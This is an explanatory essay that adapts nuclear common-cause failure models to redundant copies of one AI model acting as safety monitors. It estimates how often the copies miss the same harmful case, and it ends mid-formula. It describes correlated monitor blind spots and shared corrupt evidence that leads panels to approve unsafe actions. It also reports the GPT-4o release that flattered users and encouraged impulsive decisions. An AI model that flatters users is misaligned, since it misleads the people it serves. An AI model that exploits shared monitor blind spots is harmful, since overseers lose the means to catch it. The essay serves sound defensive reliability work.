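# Common-cause failure among copies of one AI model: estimating how often they fail together

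## What common-cause failure is and why copies of a model are exposed to it

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes two or more redundant components fail within the period that matters. Reliability engineers developed the idea in the 1970s, largely for the safety systems of nuclear plants. It applies to artificial intelligence because many copies of one AI model can run at the same time. A copy is one running instance of the model, and the copies running in the same period make up the model's fleet. Some copies do ordinary work, such as writing code, while others are monitors, which check inputs, outputs or the actions of other agents.

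Rubel (1976), an engineer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, listed a case in which three emergency generators at a power plant failed to take up their load. The engine room was not heated well enough for extreme cold, which had made the speed governors on all three sluggish. The generators were meant to back each other up, but one cold spell disabled all three. Rubel added that a plant is also more likely to lose its outside power supply in such weather, which is when it needs the generators.

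### Redundancy and the multiplication rule

Redundancy means installing more components than a job needs, so that the job continues when some of them fail. Engineers count failures per demand, where a demand is one occasion when a component has to do its job. The failure probability, q, is the chance that a single component fails on a demand. For a monitor, each harmful case is a demand, and missing it is a failure.

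Under a k-of-n rule, a system works if at least k of its n components work. Safety engineers often write this as "MooN", for M out of N, as in the formula collection *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023). A 1-of-3 system needs only one working component, while a 2-of-3 system needs a majority.

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful cases. An operator runs three copies of it on every case and blocks the action if any copy raises an alarm, which is a 1-of-3 rule. A harmful case gets through only if all three copies miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability of that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%. This rule also produces more false alarms than a single monitor, since any copy can raise one, so an operator may prefer to block only when at least two of the three copies raise an alarm. If their misses are independent, that rule lets through 0.725% of harmful cases, about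 a seventh of what a single monitor misses.

Rausand's lecture *Common Cause Failures* begins with the general formula that the probability of two failures equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*. The two separate probabilities can simply be multiplied only when the failures are independent, meaning that the first leaves the chance of the second unchanged. In practice, the dependence that matters is usually positive, so one failure makes the next more likely.

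### The floor that a shared cause sets

Suppose now that one harmful case in a hundred defeats every copy, perhaps because it contains a kind of disguise that the model never recognises. Each monitor's overall miss rate is still 5%, and its other misses, about four in every hundred cases, are still independent of the other monitors' misses. All three monitors then miss the same case 1.007% of the time, or about 10,065 times in a million harmful cases. Multiplying their miss rates would give 125.

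| Monitors, any of which can block | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 1% of cases defeat every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.007% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00001% |

A second monitor is worth having, but a third adds little and any beyond that add almost nothing, because no number of copies can bring the joint miss rate below 1%. Once one monitor has missed a case, the chance that a second also misses it is 23%, not 5%. Once two have missed it, the chance that a third does too is 87%, because two misses are strong evidence that the case is one that every copy misses.

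Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, describes the same limit for NASA's hardware, where redundancy cannot push a system's failure probability below the probability of a common-cause failure. He estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures and that, where they are significant, using more than two or three identical units brings little gain. The table assumes a fifth. With a tenth, the three monitors' failure probability still could not fall below 0.5%, which is forty times what it would be if they failed independently.

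How much a shared cause raises the miss rate also depends on the rule. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the same shared cause roughly doubles the miss rate, from 0.725% to 1.47%. Under the 1-of-3 rule, which has the lower miss rate when failures are independent, it raises the rate eightyfold.

### What copies of a model have in common

Copies of a model are more alike than two pumps of the same design, which differ in manufacturing date, hours of use and sometimes exposure to heat. The copies have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. They usually also have the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the same tools.

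The copies differ in their context, meaning the text each copy has in front of it, and in the random sampling by which the model picks each next word. Contexts vary a great deal among agents working on separate jobs. But the three redundant monitors all receive the same transcript and instructions, so sampling may be the only difference between them.

The wiki page *Common Cause Failure*, which applies nuclear-safety concepts to language models, identifies the shared base model as the main common cause in multi-agent systems. It compares separate contexts to the physical separation of equipment and calls them an enforceable defence, because a designer can guarantee that no copy sees another's text. Separate contexts keep one copy's mistake from spreading to the others, but they do not prevent a mistake that each copy would make on its own.

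CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, an entry in the Australian research agency's catalogue of design patterns for responsible AI, nonetheless recommends running several identical AI components and accepting a result only if they reach consensus. It lists higher operating cost and slower execution as drawbacks, but not shared error. By contrast, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that when agents built on one model agree, they may all be wrong in the same way, and that this looks like successful corroboration to a human supervisor. Which view is more accurate depends on what kind of errors the copies make.

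### Random and systematic error

Two monitors can each miss 5% of harmful cases in different ways. The first has an independent 5% chance of missing any case each time it runs. The second misses the same 5% of cases every time. Both get the same score on a test that runs each monitor once per case. But if three copies check every case, all three miss 0.0125% of cases with the first monitor and 5% with the second. Repetition can remove the first monitor's random error but not the second's systematic error.

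Real errors fall in between, because cases differ in difficulty. Suppose a tenth of harmful cases are hard, each copy misses half of those, and every copy catches the rest. The average miss rate is again 5%. Three copies all miss a hard case one time in eight, or 1.25% of all harmful cases, which is a hundred times the figure from multiplication. No single event makes all the copies fail together in this example. Each copy errs independently on a given case, but all have the same chance of missing it. With three copies, the results look much like those in the earlier example, but adding more would still help here. Ten copies would all miss only about 0.01% of harmful cases, whereas ten copies in the earlier example would still all miss 1%.

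Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, find almost no dependence between one model's repeated answers once the problem is fixed; the correlation comes from the spread of difficulty between problems. They also show that voting can make matters worse. A vote converges on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, extra samples make it more likely to win. If each copy misses some case 60% of the time, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time, and a majority of a thousand practically always. The misses that repetition can remove therefore depend on the rule for combining answers as well as on the model. If any single alarm is enough, repetition fails only on cases that every copy is nearly certain to miss, whereas under majority voting it fails on every case with a miss rate above one half.

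On short tasks with clear answers, most of the error of actual models seems to be systematic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. If each run had an independent 70% chance of success on every problem, all five would agree on only 17% of them. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness enters each word choice, at a fairly low 0.3. They warn that the random share would be larger at higher temperatures, or on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

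Repeated failures often match in their details too. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) describes a test in which six vision models followed tangled paths and named eight colours in order, with three attempts per image. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are so many possible sequences that this is very unlikely to be chance. An operator who compared the two answers would have taken the match as evidence that they were correct.

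Failures that look different are not proof of independence either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines programs that language models wrote separately for the same problems. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 distinct patterns, but most of the failures shared a single fault, which was relying on global rules of thumb where the problem required reasoning about the structure of the input. Eleven of the 34 programs came from one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

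*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides counterevidence. It splits a fixed model's errors into bias, a tendency towards a particular wrong outcome, and variance, the scatter around the model's typical answer. Across multiple-choice questions, software tasks and safety questions, the share due to variance grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions, and combining several samples reduced that share. If monitors behave the same way, redundancy should help more with long, difficult reviews than the programming results suggest.

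*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) disputes the measure behind this finding. Whenever a model's most common answer to a question is right, the measure counts all of the error on that question as variance, even if the model rarely gives a different answer. It rates the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models as less consistent than the smallest, whereas four alternative measures show inconsistency falling from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The original measure is defensible for a majority vote, because voting removes errors when the most common answer is right. But it is a poor guide to how often copies disagree, and it leaves open whether larger models fail more randomly than smaller ones.

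### From reactor safety to fleets of copies

Nuclear engineers met the same difficulty with far less data. Rubel remarked that reliability analysis was built on random, independent component failures, a simplification that had served designers well. Common-mode failures, as engineers then called them, were the "tigers" in that scheme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, a landmark estimate of accident risks at American plants, included them. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, quotes a contemporary critic at the Rand Corporation who judged the study's method for estimating them "extremely weak".

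Karl Fleming proposed a simpler method in a 1974 report, *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. His beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that make the whole group fail. In the example of the three monitors, such causes account for 1 of the 5 percentage points, so β is 0.2. Other engineers added more flexible models over the next decade. According to *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory still maintain a database of common-cause events from American plants, dating back to 1980, and use it to estimate the parameters of such models.

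These models are parametric, meaning that they use a few numbers in place of a full joint distribution. For three monitors, the full distribution has a probability for each of the eight possible patterns of catches and misses. Because the eight add up to one, only seven have to be estimated. For ten monitors, the number is 1,023. If the monitors are interchangeable, only the count of failures matters, and ten numbers are enough for ten monitors. The beta-factor model uses just two, q and β, for a group of any size. As Stott and colleagues note, an analyst who uses a parametric model need not identify and list every cause. But the analyst has to assume something about how failures spread through the group, and there may be few records to check that assumption against.

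*Common Cause Failure* argues that the nuclear methods depend on a history of failures in similar equipment, and that no such history exists for the reasoning errors of language models. It concludes that the most defensible course for now is to give a safety case no credit for redundancy among agents and to rely on human oversight as the independent barrier. The claim that no failure history exists is now weaker, because the 15,840 graded runs that Zhou and colleagues analysed provide a partial one. Such data cannot be collected for pumps, since a pump never meets exactly the same demand twice in the same condition, whereas an experimenter can give copies of a model the same task as often as they like. But results from sets of five runs on programming problems may not carry over to a fleet of thousands of copies trying to evade a monitor. It is still an open question whether a statistical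 model with two or three parameters, fitted to data of this kind, can give a usable probability that the copies in an AI fleet will fail together.

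## Deciding what counts as failing together

Before collecting any data, an analyst has to decide which copies belong to the group, what counts as a failure, and how close in time the failures must fall. For pumps in a nuclear plant, most of these definitions follow from the plant itself. The group is the set of pumps that can do one job, a failure is a pump that does not start or does not keep running, and the window is the time for which the reactor needs the water. A fleet of copies has no ready-made definitions, and at least three quite different events could be called copies failing together.

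### Same case, same hour, same defect

Monitors that vote on one transcript have a same-case failure when every copy gets the same case wrong. An experimenter can measure how often this happens by giving the whole group many cases and counting those that all of them get wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. In about half of the errors on those 51 items, a model called something a contradiction when it was not.

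That 5.1% applies only when all the judges assess the same item. In the earlier example, where one harmful case in a hundred defeats every copy, three monitors all miss a shared case 1.007% of the time. If each monitor instead gets a different case, chosen at random, all three miss 0.0125% of the time. Each monitor's own miss rate is unchanged, but a single hard case can no longer defeat all three.

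Copies on separate jobs can still fail in the same hour if something disturbs many of them at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2025), some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at or inside intersections with dark traffic lights, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage. But the company also described a weakness of its own, which a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Occasionally a car requests remote confirmation before it goes, and so many cars did this at once that a backlog formed and responses came late. The commentary adds that some robotaxis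 were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote assistance handles each car separately.

No same-case test would have predicted this, because the problem was the queue for remote staff. If staff can answer 60 requests an hour and 90 arrive each hour, 60 cars are waiting after two hours, although no car drives worse than before. Estimating how often such failures happen requires a log of disturbances and of how many copies each one stopped. The disturbances also vary in kind. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes how dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power.

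A latent defect sits in every copy and does nothing until something triggers it. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, so that it would discard a session's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug made it discard the reasoning on every later turn as well. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Human reviewers and automated tests had missed the bug, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

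Each session failed only when its own user returned from a break, so the failures were scattered over those fifteen days. Hourly counts would have shown a higher background rate but no obvious cluster. Giving the same task to a hundred fresh sessions would not have revealed the defect, because a fresh session has never been idle. For a latent defect, the important numbers are how often its trigger occurs and how long the defect lasts before someone finds it, and neither voting results nor a log of blackouts contains them.

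### Causes, triggers and coupling factors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines terms for analysing such events in NUREG/CR-5485, its 1998 guidelines on modelling common-cause failures. The root cause is the most basic reason for a failure, the one whose correction would stop it happening again. A conditioning event makes a component more likely to fail but does not cause the failure. A trigger event starts the change to the failed state, whether or not anyone notices at the time. The coupling factor is the characteristic that exposes a whole group of components to the same cause.

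In the Claude Code case, the root cause was an error in the code that discarded old reasoning. Releasing that code was the conditioning event, because it left every session vulnerable to the failure. The trigger was an hour's idleness, and the coupling factor was the release that the sessions shared. A trigger can also occur well before the failure appears. In the cold engine room Rubel described, the governors had become sluggish before anyone needed the generators.

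Distinguishing cause from coupling helps in choosing a remedy. Correcting a root cause prevents the failure, while removing a coupling factor leaves single failures as common as before but stops them from happening together. If Anthropic had released its change to a tenth of users first, those users would have hit the same bug, but the rest would have avoided it if the trial had lasted long enough to expose it.

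NUREG/CR-5485 sorts coupling factors into three classes. Hardware factors include a shared design or manufacturer, operational factors include shared procedures and maintenance schedules, and environmental factors include a shared room or water supply. A matching list for copies of a model might look like this:

| Coupling factor | Class | How one cause reaches many copies | What would loosen the link |
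|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hardware | Every copy has the same blind spots | A different model |
| Serving software and chips | Hardware | A bug in a compiler or router affects every copy that depends on it | A second provider or type of chip |
| Tools | Hardware | A faulty search or test tool returns the same wrong result to all | A second tool for the same job |
| System prompt | Operation | A badly worded instruction misleads every copy that receives it | Prompts with different wording |
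| Simultaneous updates | Operation | One release changes the whole fleet within hours | Release in stages |
| Retrieved documents | Environment | Copies rely on the same false or outdated page | Separate sources |
| Shared inputs | Environment | Copies meet the same hard case or the same blackout | Separate cases, except in a vote |

The classes fit AI models only loosely. Weights correspond to a pump's design, but one could just as easily count the serving software as part of the environment. Copies share their weights by definition, whereas an operator can vary the other factors in the table without changing the model. Copies that vote on a case must also share that case, though they need not share all their evidence about it.

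### Incidents in deployed fleets

Developers' accounts of recent incidents illustrate several of these factors. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the release to 24 and 25 April. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, and the next day began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The fleet therefore ran the faulty version for four or five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although not all of them would have used that model in those days.

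OpenAI attributed the change to several adjustments in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on standard evaluations and the users who tried it liked it, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy, so by the measures OpenAI was using at the time, no copy had failed.

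The definition of failure therefore has to cover degraded behaviour as well as plain errors, and analysts have to settle it before they start counting. Nuclear analysts separate complete common-cause events, in which every component in the group fails, from partial ones, and they give a component that was only degraded a weight below one. An analyst of AI models could likewise give a partial weight to an answer that is somewhat too agreeable, but would first need a scale for rating excessive agreeableness.

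The bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 came from the systems that served the models. From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, rising to 16% in the worst hour after a change in load balancing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the increase to 29 August and the fix to 4 September.

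An operator with three Sonnet 4 monitors could not have worked out from that 16% how often requests from all three would be misrouted together. All three would have gone to the wrong servers 0.4% of the time if the system had routed each request independently, and 16% of the time if it had always sent them together. Routing was "sticky", meaning that later requests tended to follow earlier ones to the same server, so 16% may be closer to the true rate for monitors that shared a route.

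The other two bugs overlapped with the first. One was a server misconfiguration. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the other as a latent bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's log lists a bug that affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and later adds Opus 3 to the affected models. So a fault in serving software can affect several models at once while leaving most copies of each unaffected.

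Besides the discarded reasoning, Claude Code had two other problems in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users had long waits, and it reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. On 16 April, it added a system-prompt instruction telling Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. None of the three problems affected customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API.

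These changes reached different users on different dates, and the result looked to Anthropic like a broad, inconsistent decline that was at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. An analyst using only complaints might have recorded one long event instead of three. It is debatable whether the lower reasoning setting was a failure, since Anthropic chose it knowing that it slightly reduced quality.

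### Where to draw the group's boundary

Grouping copies by identical weights would have been wrong for the Claude Code incidents, because it would have included copies that never received the bad instruction and left out copies of other models that did. Nuclear analysts have also struggled to decide which components to group together. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* sets out how the regulator now draws these boundaries in its risk models of American plants.

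Analysts usually group only redundant components within one system, such as the discharge valves of a set of backup pumps. The NRC considers two redundant components similar enough to group if analysts use the same failure data for both. Emergency diesel generators from different manufacturers can therefore belong to the same group. A separate generator for total blackouts usually has its own failure data, so it stays outside the group. The NRC acknowledges that leaving it out understates the risk, because the generators probably still share maintenance practices and surroundings.

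This test would wrongly put two monitors with the same weights but different prompts in separate groups if their miss rates differed, even though both would still have any blind spot that comes from the weights. Similar average failure rates are a reasonable sign that two diesel generators have a lot in common. But an analyst knows exactly what copies of a model have in common and can group them by that instead.

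The NRC is also wary of treating components at different reactors as one group. Some of its models applied the common-cause parameters estimated for one reactor's generators to the combined generators of two neighbouring reactors. To check this, the NRC reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021. In 74 of them, all the components in the group failed. Only 10 of the 341 involved similar components at two reactors on one site, and all the components failed in only 3 of those 10. The NRC concluded that the parameters overstated the risk across reactors, in some cases significantly.

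As a stopgap, it tells analysts to multiply the parameters for failures across reactors by 0.1. In its example of four generators at a two-reactor site, this lowers the probability that all four fail from 46 in a million to 4.6 in a million. The factor is a rough judgement. The database records events reactor by reactor, so the reviewers could have missed cases in which one component failed at each reactor. The 341 events presumably also include some at plants with only one reactor, where no failure across reactors was possible. For battery chargers and some strainer failures, the NRC recommends a factor of 0.2 or more. It also warns that ice or marine life in the cooling water could link two reactors as strongly as two pumps in one system.

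For copies, the size of any such discount should depend on the cause, so a single tenfold discount for all causes would have no basis. Suppose an operator measures how often three monitors fail together in one company's deployment and wants to use the result in another's. Failures caused by the prompt, the documents or the servers may well be weaker or absent in the second deployment. But failures caused by the weights should carry over in full whenever the same kind of case occurs, because the weights are identical.

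The NRC's models leave out failures shared by similar components in different systems, because including them would make the groups too large and complex for the available models and data. The NRC calls this omission nonconservative, meaning that it tends to understate risk. Such failures matter a great deal for AI. An agent that writes code and a monitor that checks it do different jobs, so usual nuclear practice would put them in different groups. But if both run on one model, a blind spot in the weights could cause the agent to write a flaw and the monitor to miss it.

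Analysts of AI fleets also cannot easily follow the NRC's advice to put each component in only one group where possible, which is meant to avoid counting the same risk twice. A single copy shares its weights with one set of copies, its prompt with another and its server with a third. An analyst could keep all three groups and avoid double counting by assigning each recorded failure to one cause, but estimating parameters this way requires good records. Regulators of driverless cars have sometimes acted as though the whole fleet were one group. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported in November 2026 on a statewide order that followed encounters with construction zones on a single highway.

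### Reviewers that share evidence

Even monitors with nothing else in common can fail together if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose two monitors consult a document index that is corrupt 2% of the time. Each misses 5% of harmful cases when the index is sound and 95% when it is corrupt, and their errors are independent within each state. Overall, each monitor misses 6.8% of cases. Both miss the same case 2.05% of the time, over four times the 0.46% expected if their misses were independent overall. Testing only with a sound index would have given an estimate of 0.25%.

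He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, use a standard identity to separate the two sources of dependence:

Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z])

F₁ is 1 if the first reviewer fails and 0 otherwise, F₂ is the same for the second reviewer, and Z is the state of the shared cause. The first term is the dependence that remains once that state is known, which is zero in the example. The second term arises because the shared cause raises or lowers both failure probabilities together. It equals 0.0159, the whole gap between 2.05% and 0.46%.

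To describe how exposed a group is, He and Yu count the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. They call this number the structural epistemic cut. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three reviewers read the same stale sensor feed, the cut is one. Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the cut, because the original three can still approve the action. The cut doesn't measure how likely the faults are, and it covers only the faults the analyst has thought to list.

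They also designed 120 tasks to test the idea. The proposed action is unsafe in 80 of them and safe in the other 40. Each task comes with three packages of evidence, and any accurate one is enough to decide correctly. In the unsafe tasks, the first package is corrupt. In one such task, the proposed action is to delete a copy of a database that is still handling three queries. The corrupt package shows no queries, while the other two, drawn from network traffic and the database's own records, show activity.

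The design compares four panels of three reviewers, which use either one model or three and see either the corrupt package alone or one package each. He and Yu specified these tasks but did not report results from running language models on them. Their published percentages come from a separate simulation with programmed reviewers. The rates at which those panels approved unsafe actions while a fault was present were:

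| Panel | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

These figures follow almost entirely from the simulation's assumptions. If each reviewer accepts a corrupt reading 94% of the time, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives a 99% chance that at least two of three accept it. As He and Yu point out, the comparison also left out any defect common to all copies of one model, so the one-model and three-model panels were bound to score alike. A blind spot in the weights could make all three copies fail even with separate evidence, and some models might notice that a reading looked stale. Running the 120 tasks on actual models would measure both effects. An operator with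 identical monitors would learn most from comparing the two one-model panels, because giving each copy a different source of evidence may be easier than finding a second model that is good enough.

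## Choosing a common-cause failure model

After defining the group and the failure, an analyst needs a model to calculate the chance that two, three or more copies fail together from a few numbers. The example is again three identical monitors that each miss 5% of harmful cases (q = 0.05).

### Basic events and symmetry

The basic parameter model sorts failures by the set of components that a single cause disables. For three monitors, Q₁ is the probability that a cause makes one particular monitor fail and spares the other two. Q₂ is the probability that a cause makes one particular pair fail, and Q₃ the probability that a cause makes all three fail. Each monitor belongs to two pairs, so its total failure probability is

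q = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

In a group of n, the term for causes that make exactly k members fail is C(n−1, k−1)Qₖ, where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose the other k−1 members.

Engineers call each of these failures a basic event and treat basic events as independent. Three monitors have seven basic events (three singles, three pairs and one triple), but the model needs only three probabilities because it assumes symmetry. Rausand splits that assumption into three parts: all components have the same failure rate, all combinations of the same size are equally likely, and removing some components does not change how often the rest fail. The last part holds for monitors that answer separately but not for copies that share a workload, since removing one can overload the others.

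All three monitors miss a case if one cause hits them all, if a pair shares a cause and the third fails alone, or if each fails alone. Adding up these routes, and doing the same for two or more misses, gives

P(all three miss) ≈ Q₃ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₁³

P(at least two miss) ≈ Q₃ + 3Q₂ + 3Q₁²

These are rare-event approximations, which ignore the small chance that two routes occur on the same case.

The symmetry assumption is a problem when the members of a group differ. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the regulator's analysts, notes that the models in current use assume one failure probability for the whole group. In *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (2026), Bäckström, He and colleagues describe how to avoid this by specifying the shared probabilities directly and letting each component keep its own total failure probability. Suppose Q₂ is 0.00125 and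 Q₃ is 0.0025, but one of the three monitors has a weaker prompt and misses 8% of cases. Its independent part is then 0.08 − 2 × 0.00125 − 0.0025 = 0.075, while the other two have 0.045.

A cruder version treats a component's whole failure probability as independent and adds the shared events on top. This overstates the ordinary monitors' miss rate at 5.5% instead of 5%, but it allows a component to belong to several groups at once. That would suit copies of a model, whose groups overlap, though the risk software that Bäckström and colleagues describe does not yet offer it.

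### The beta factor

The beta-factor model assumes that every shared cause hits the whole group:

Q₁ = (1 − β)q, Q₃ = βq, and all the terms in between are zero

With β = 0.1, Q₁ is 0.045 and Q₃ is 0.005. All three monitors then miss the same harmful case 0.51% of the time, and at least two miss it 1.11% of the time.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out that the model's shared-failure term is the same under any voting rule. Here it is 0.5% whether the operator needs one working monitor or two. It makes up nearly all of the risk under the 1-of-3 rule but less than half under the 2-of-3 rule, because two independent misses are then enough to cause a failure.

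Engineers without failure data can set β with a checklist. Humphreys's 1987 checklist grades eight features of a system, such as separation, similarity and training, and gives values from about 0.001 to 0.30. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, has 37 questions and gives values from 0.01 to 0.10 for sensors and for the devices that carry out a safety action. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of its questions are ambiguous and that its scores seem arbitrary. Neither range is a safe guide for copies of a model, because a monitor that missed the same 5% of cases on every run would have a β of 1.

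The beta-factor model is easy to misuse when an improvement reduces shared failures. Suppose an operator halves the shared misses in the example, from 0.5% of cases to 0.25%, and the independent misses stay the same. Each monitor's miss rate, q, falls from 5% to 4.75%, and β falls to 0.053. An analyst who instead lowers β to 0.05 and leaves q at 5% has raised the independent part from 4.5% to 4.75%, as if the fix had created new errors. Rausand notes that analysts often forget to correct for this. The C-factor model avoids the problem by expressing shared failures as a fraction of independent ones. In the example, C is 0.111, and halving it lowers q to 4.75% without further adjustment.

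### Causes that hit only part of a group

The multiple Greek letter model extends the beta factor to partial failures. Its β is the probability that, when a copy fails, the cause also hits at least one other copy. This is wider than the beta factor proper, which counts only causes that hit the whole group. A second parameter, γ, is the probability that a cause already shared by two copies hits a further one. For a group of three,

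Q₁ = (1 − β)q, Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)q, Q₃ = βγq

With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, these come to 0.045, 0.00125 and 0.0025. The probability that all three monitors miss a harmful case is 0.28%. The probability that at least two miss it is 0.25% + 0.375% + 0.61%, or about 1.2%. Without the rare-event approximation the figure is 1.21%, so the approximation adds little error.

Setting γ to 1 rules out failures shared by exactly two members and leaves Q₃ = βq, which is the beta-factor model. A group of four needs a third letter, δ, and each further member adds another. Counting q, the model has n parameters for a group of n, as many as the basic parameter model.

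In this example, the beta factor model is cautious under the 1-of-3 rule but not under the 2-of-3 rule. It assumes that every shared failure hits all three copies, and gives a failure probability of 0.51% under the 1-of-3 rule, against 0.28% if some causes hit only two copies. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the figures are 1.11% and 1.23%. With β fixed, each copy suffers shared failures equally often in both models. If some causes hit only two copies, there must be more causes to produce the same number of failures, and any one of them defeats a majority vote. The shared part of the 2-of-3 failure probability is βq(3 − γ)/2, which is smallest when γ is 1, as the beta factor model assumes. An operator who relies on a majority vote could therefore understate the shared part by up to a third by using that model.

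### Counting events with alpha factors

The Greek letters are hard to estimate directly. According to the NRC, analysts usually calculate them from alpha factors. An alpha factor is the share of all failure events that involve exactly a given number of group members, so it can be calculated from event counts. If records for a group of three contain 90 single failures, 6 double and 4 triple, α₂ is 6/100, or 0.06. The NRC uses the alpha-factor model in its own plant models, while plant operators typically use either alpha factors or Greek letters.

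Both sets of parameters describe the same basic events, so an analyst can convert one into the other:

αₖ = C(n, k)Qₖ / Σⱼ C(n, j)Qⱼ

In the example, the three kinds of single failure add up to 0.135, the three pairs to 0.00375, and the triple is 0.0025. Dividing each by their total, 0.14125, gives α₁ = 0.9558, α₂ = 0.0265 and α₃ = 0.0177. The alpha factors sum to one, so a group of n has n − 1 free ones, and q makes n parameters again. The return journey for a group of three is

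αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃

β = (2α₂ + 3α₃)/αₜ, γ = 3α₃/(2α₂ + 3α₃)

which recovers 0.1 and 0.5. To get the basic-event probabilities back, the formula is Qₖ = k αₖ q / [αₜ C(n−1, k−1)].

That last formula assumes that all the components face each demand together, but nuclear plants often test redundant equipment in turn. Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, describe this staggered testing, in which engineers test one component at a time and check the others only if it has failed. Testing one pump can reveal a failure of the whole group but not a different pump that has failed alone, so single failures make up a smaller share of the events found. For the example group, staggered tests would give alpha factors of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The formula for staggered testing, which is the one in the NRC handbook, is simpler: Qₖ = αₖq /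 C(n−1, k−1).

Monitors that vote all receive the case at once, so the formula for simultaneous demands applies to their alpha factors. With α₃ = 0.0177, the formula for staggered testing would give Q₃ = 0.0009, about a third of the correct 0.0025.

An analyst can also use the staggered shares after finding one failure. If a monitor has missed a case, there is a 90% chance that the cause affected it alone, a 5% chance that it affected one other monitor and a 5% chance that it affected both others. Bäckström and colleagues describe three ways for risk software to treat the remaining components after such a discovery: leave their failure probabilities unchanged, count them as failed, or recalculate the probabilities using the conditional shares. In the example, a second monitor's miss probability would be 5%, 100% or about 12%, respectively. Leaving it at 5% is right only if the analyst has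 evidence that the cause was confined to the first monitor.

### Shocks

Krcal and Bäckström contrast all these models with shock models, which begin with an outside event and ask how many components it disables. The best known is the binomial failure rate model, which Rausand and Lundteigen trace to Vesely in 1977. Shocks arrive at random, and each one makes every component fail with the same probability, p, independently of the others. Later versions add lethal shocks that fail the whole group. Vesely's shocks arrive over time, but for monitors it is more natural to ask how often a case contains one. If s is the probability of an ordinary shock, w that of a lethal one, and Q_I the probability that a copy fails with no shock at all, then for three copies

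Q₁ = Q_I + sp(1 − p)², Q₂ = sp²(1 − p), Q₃ = sp³ + w

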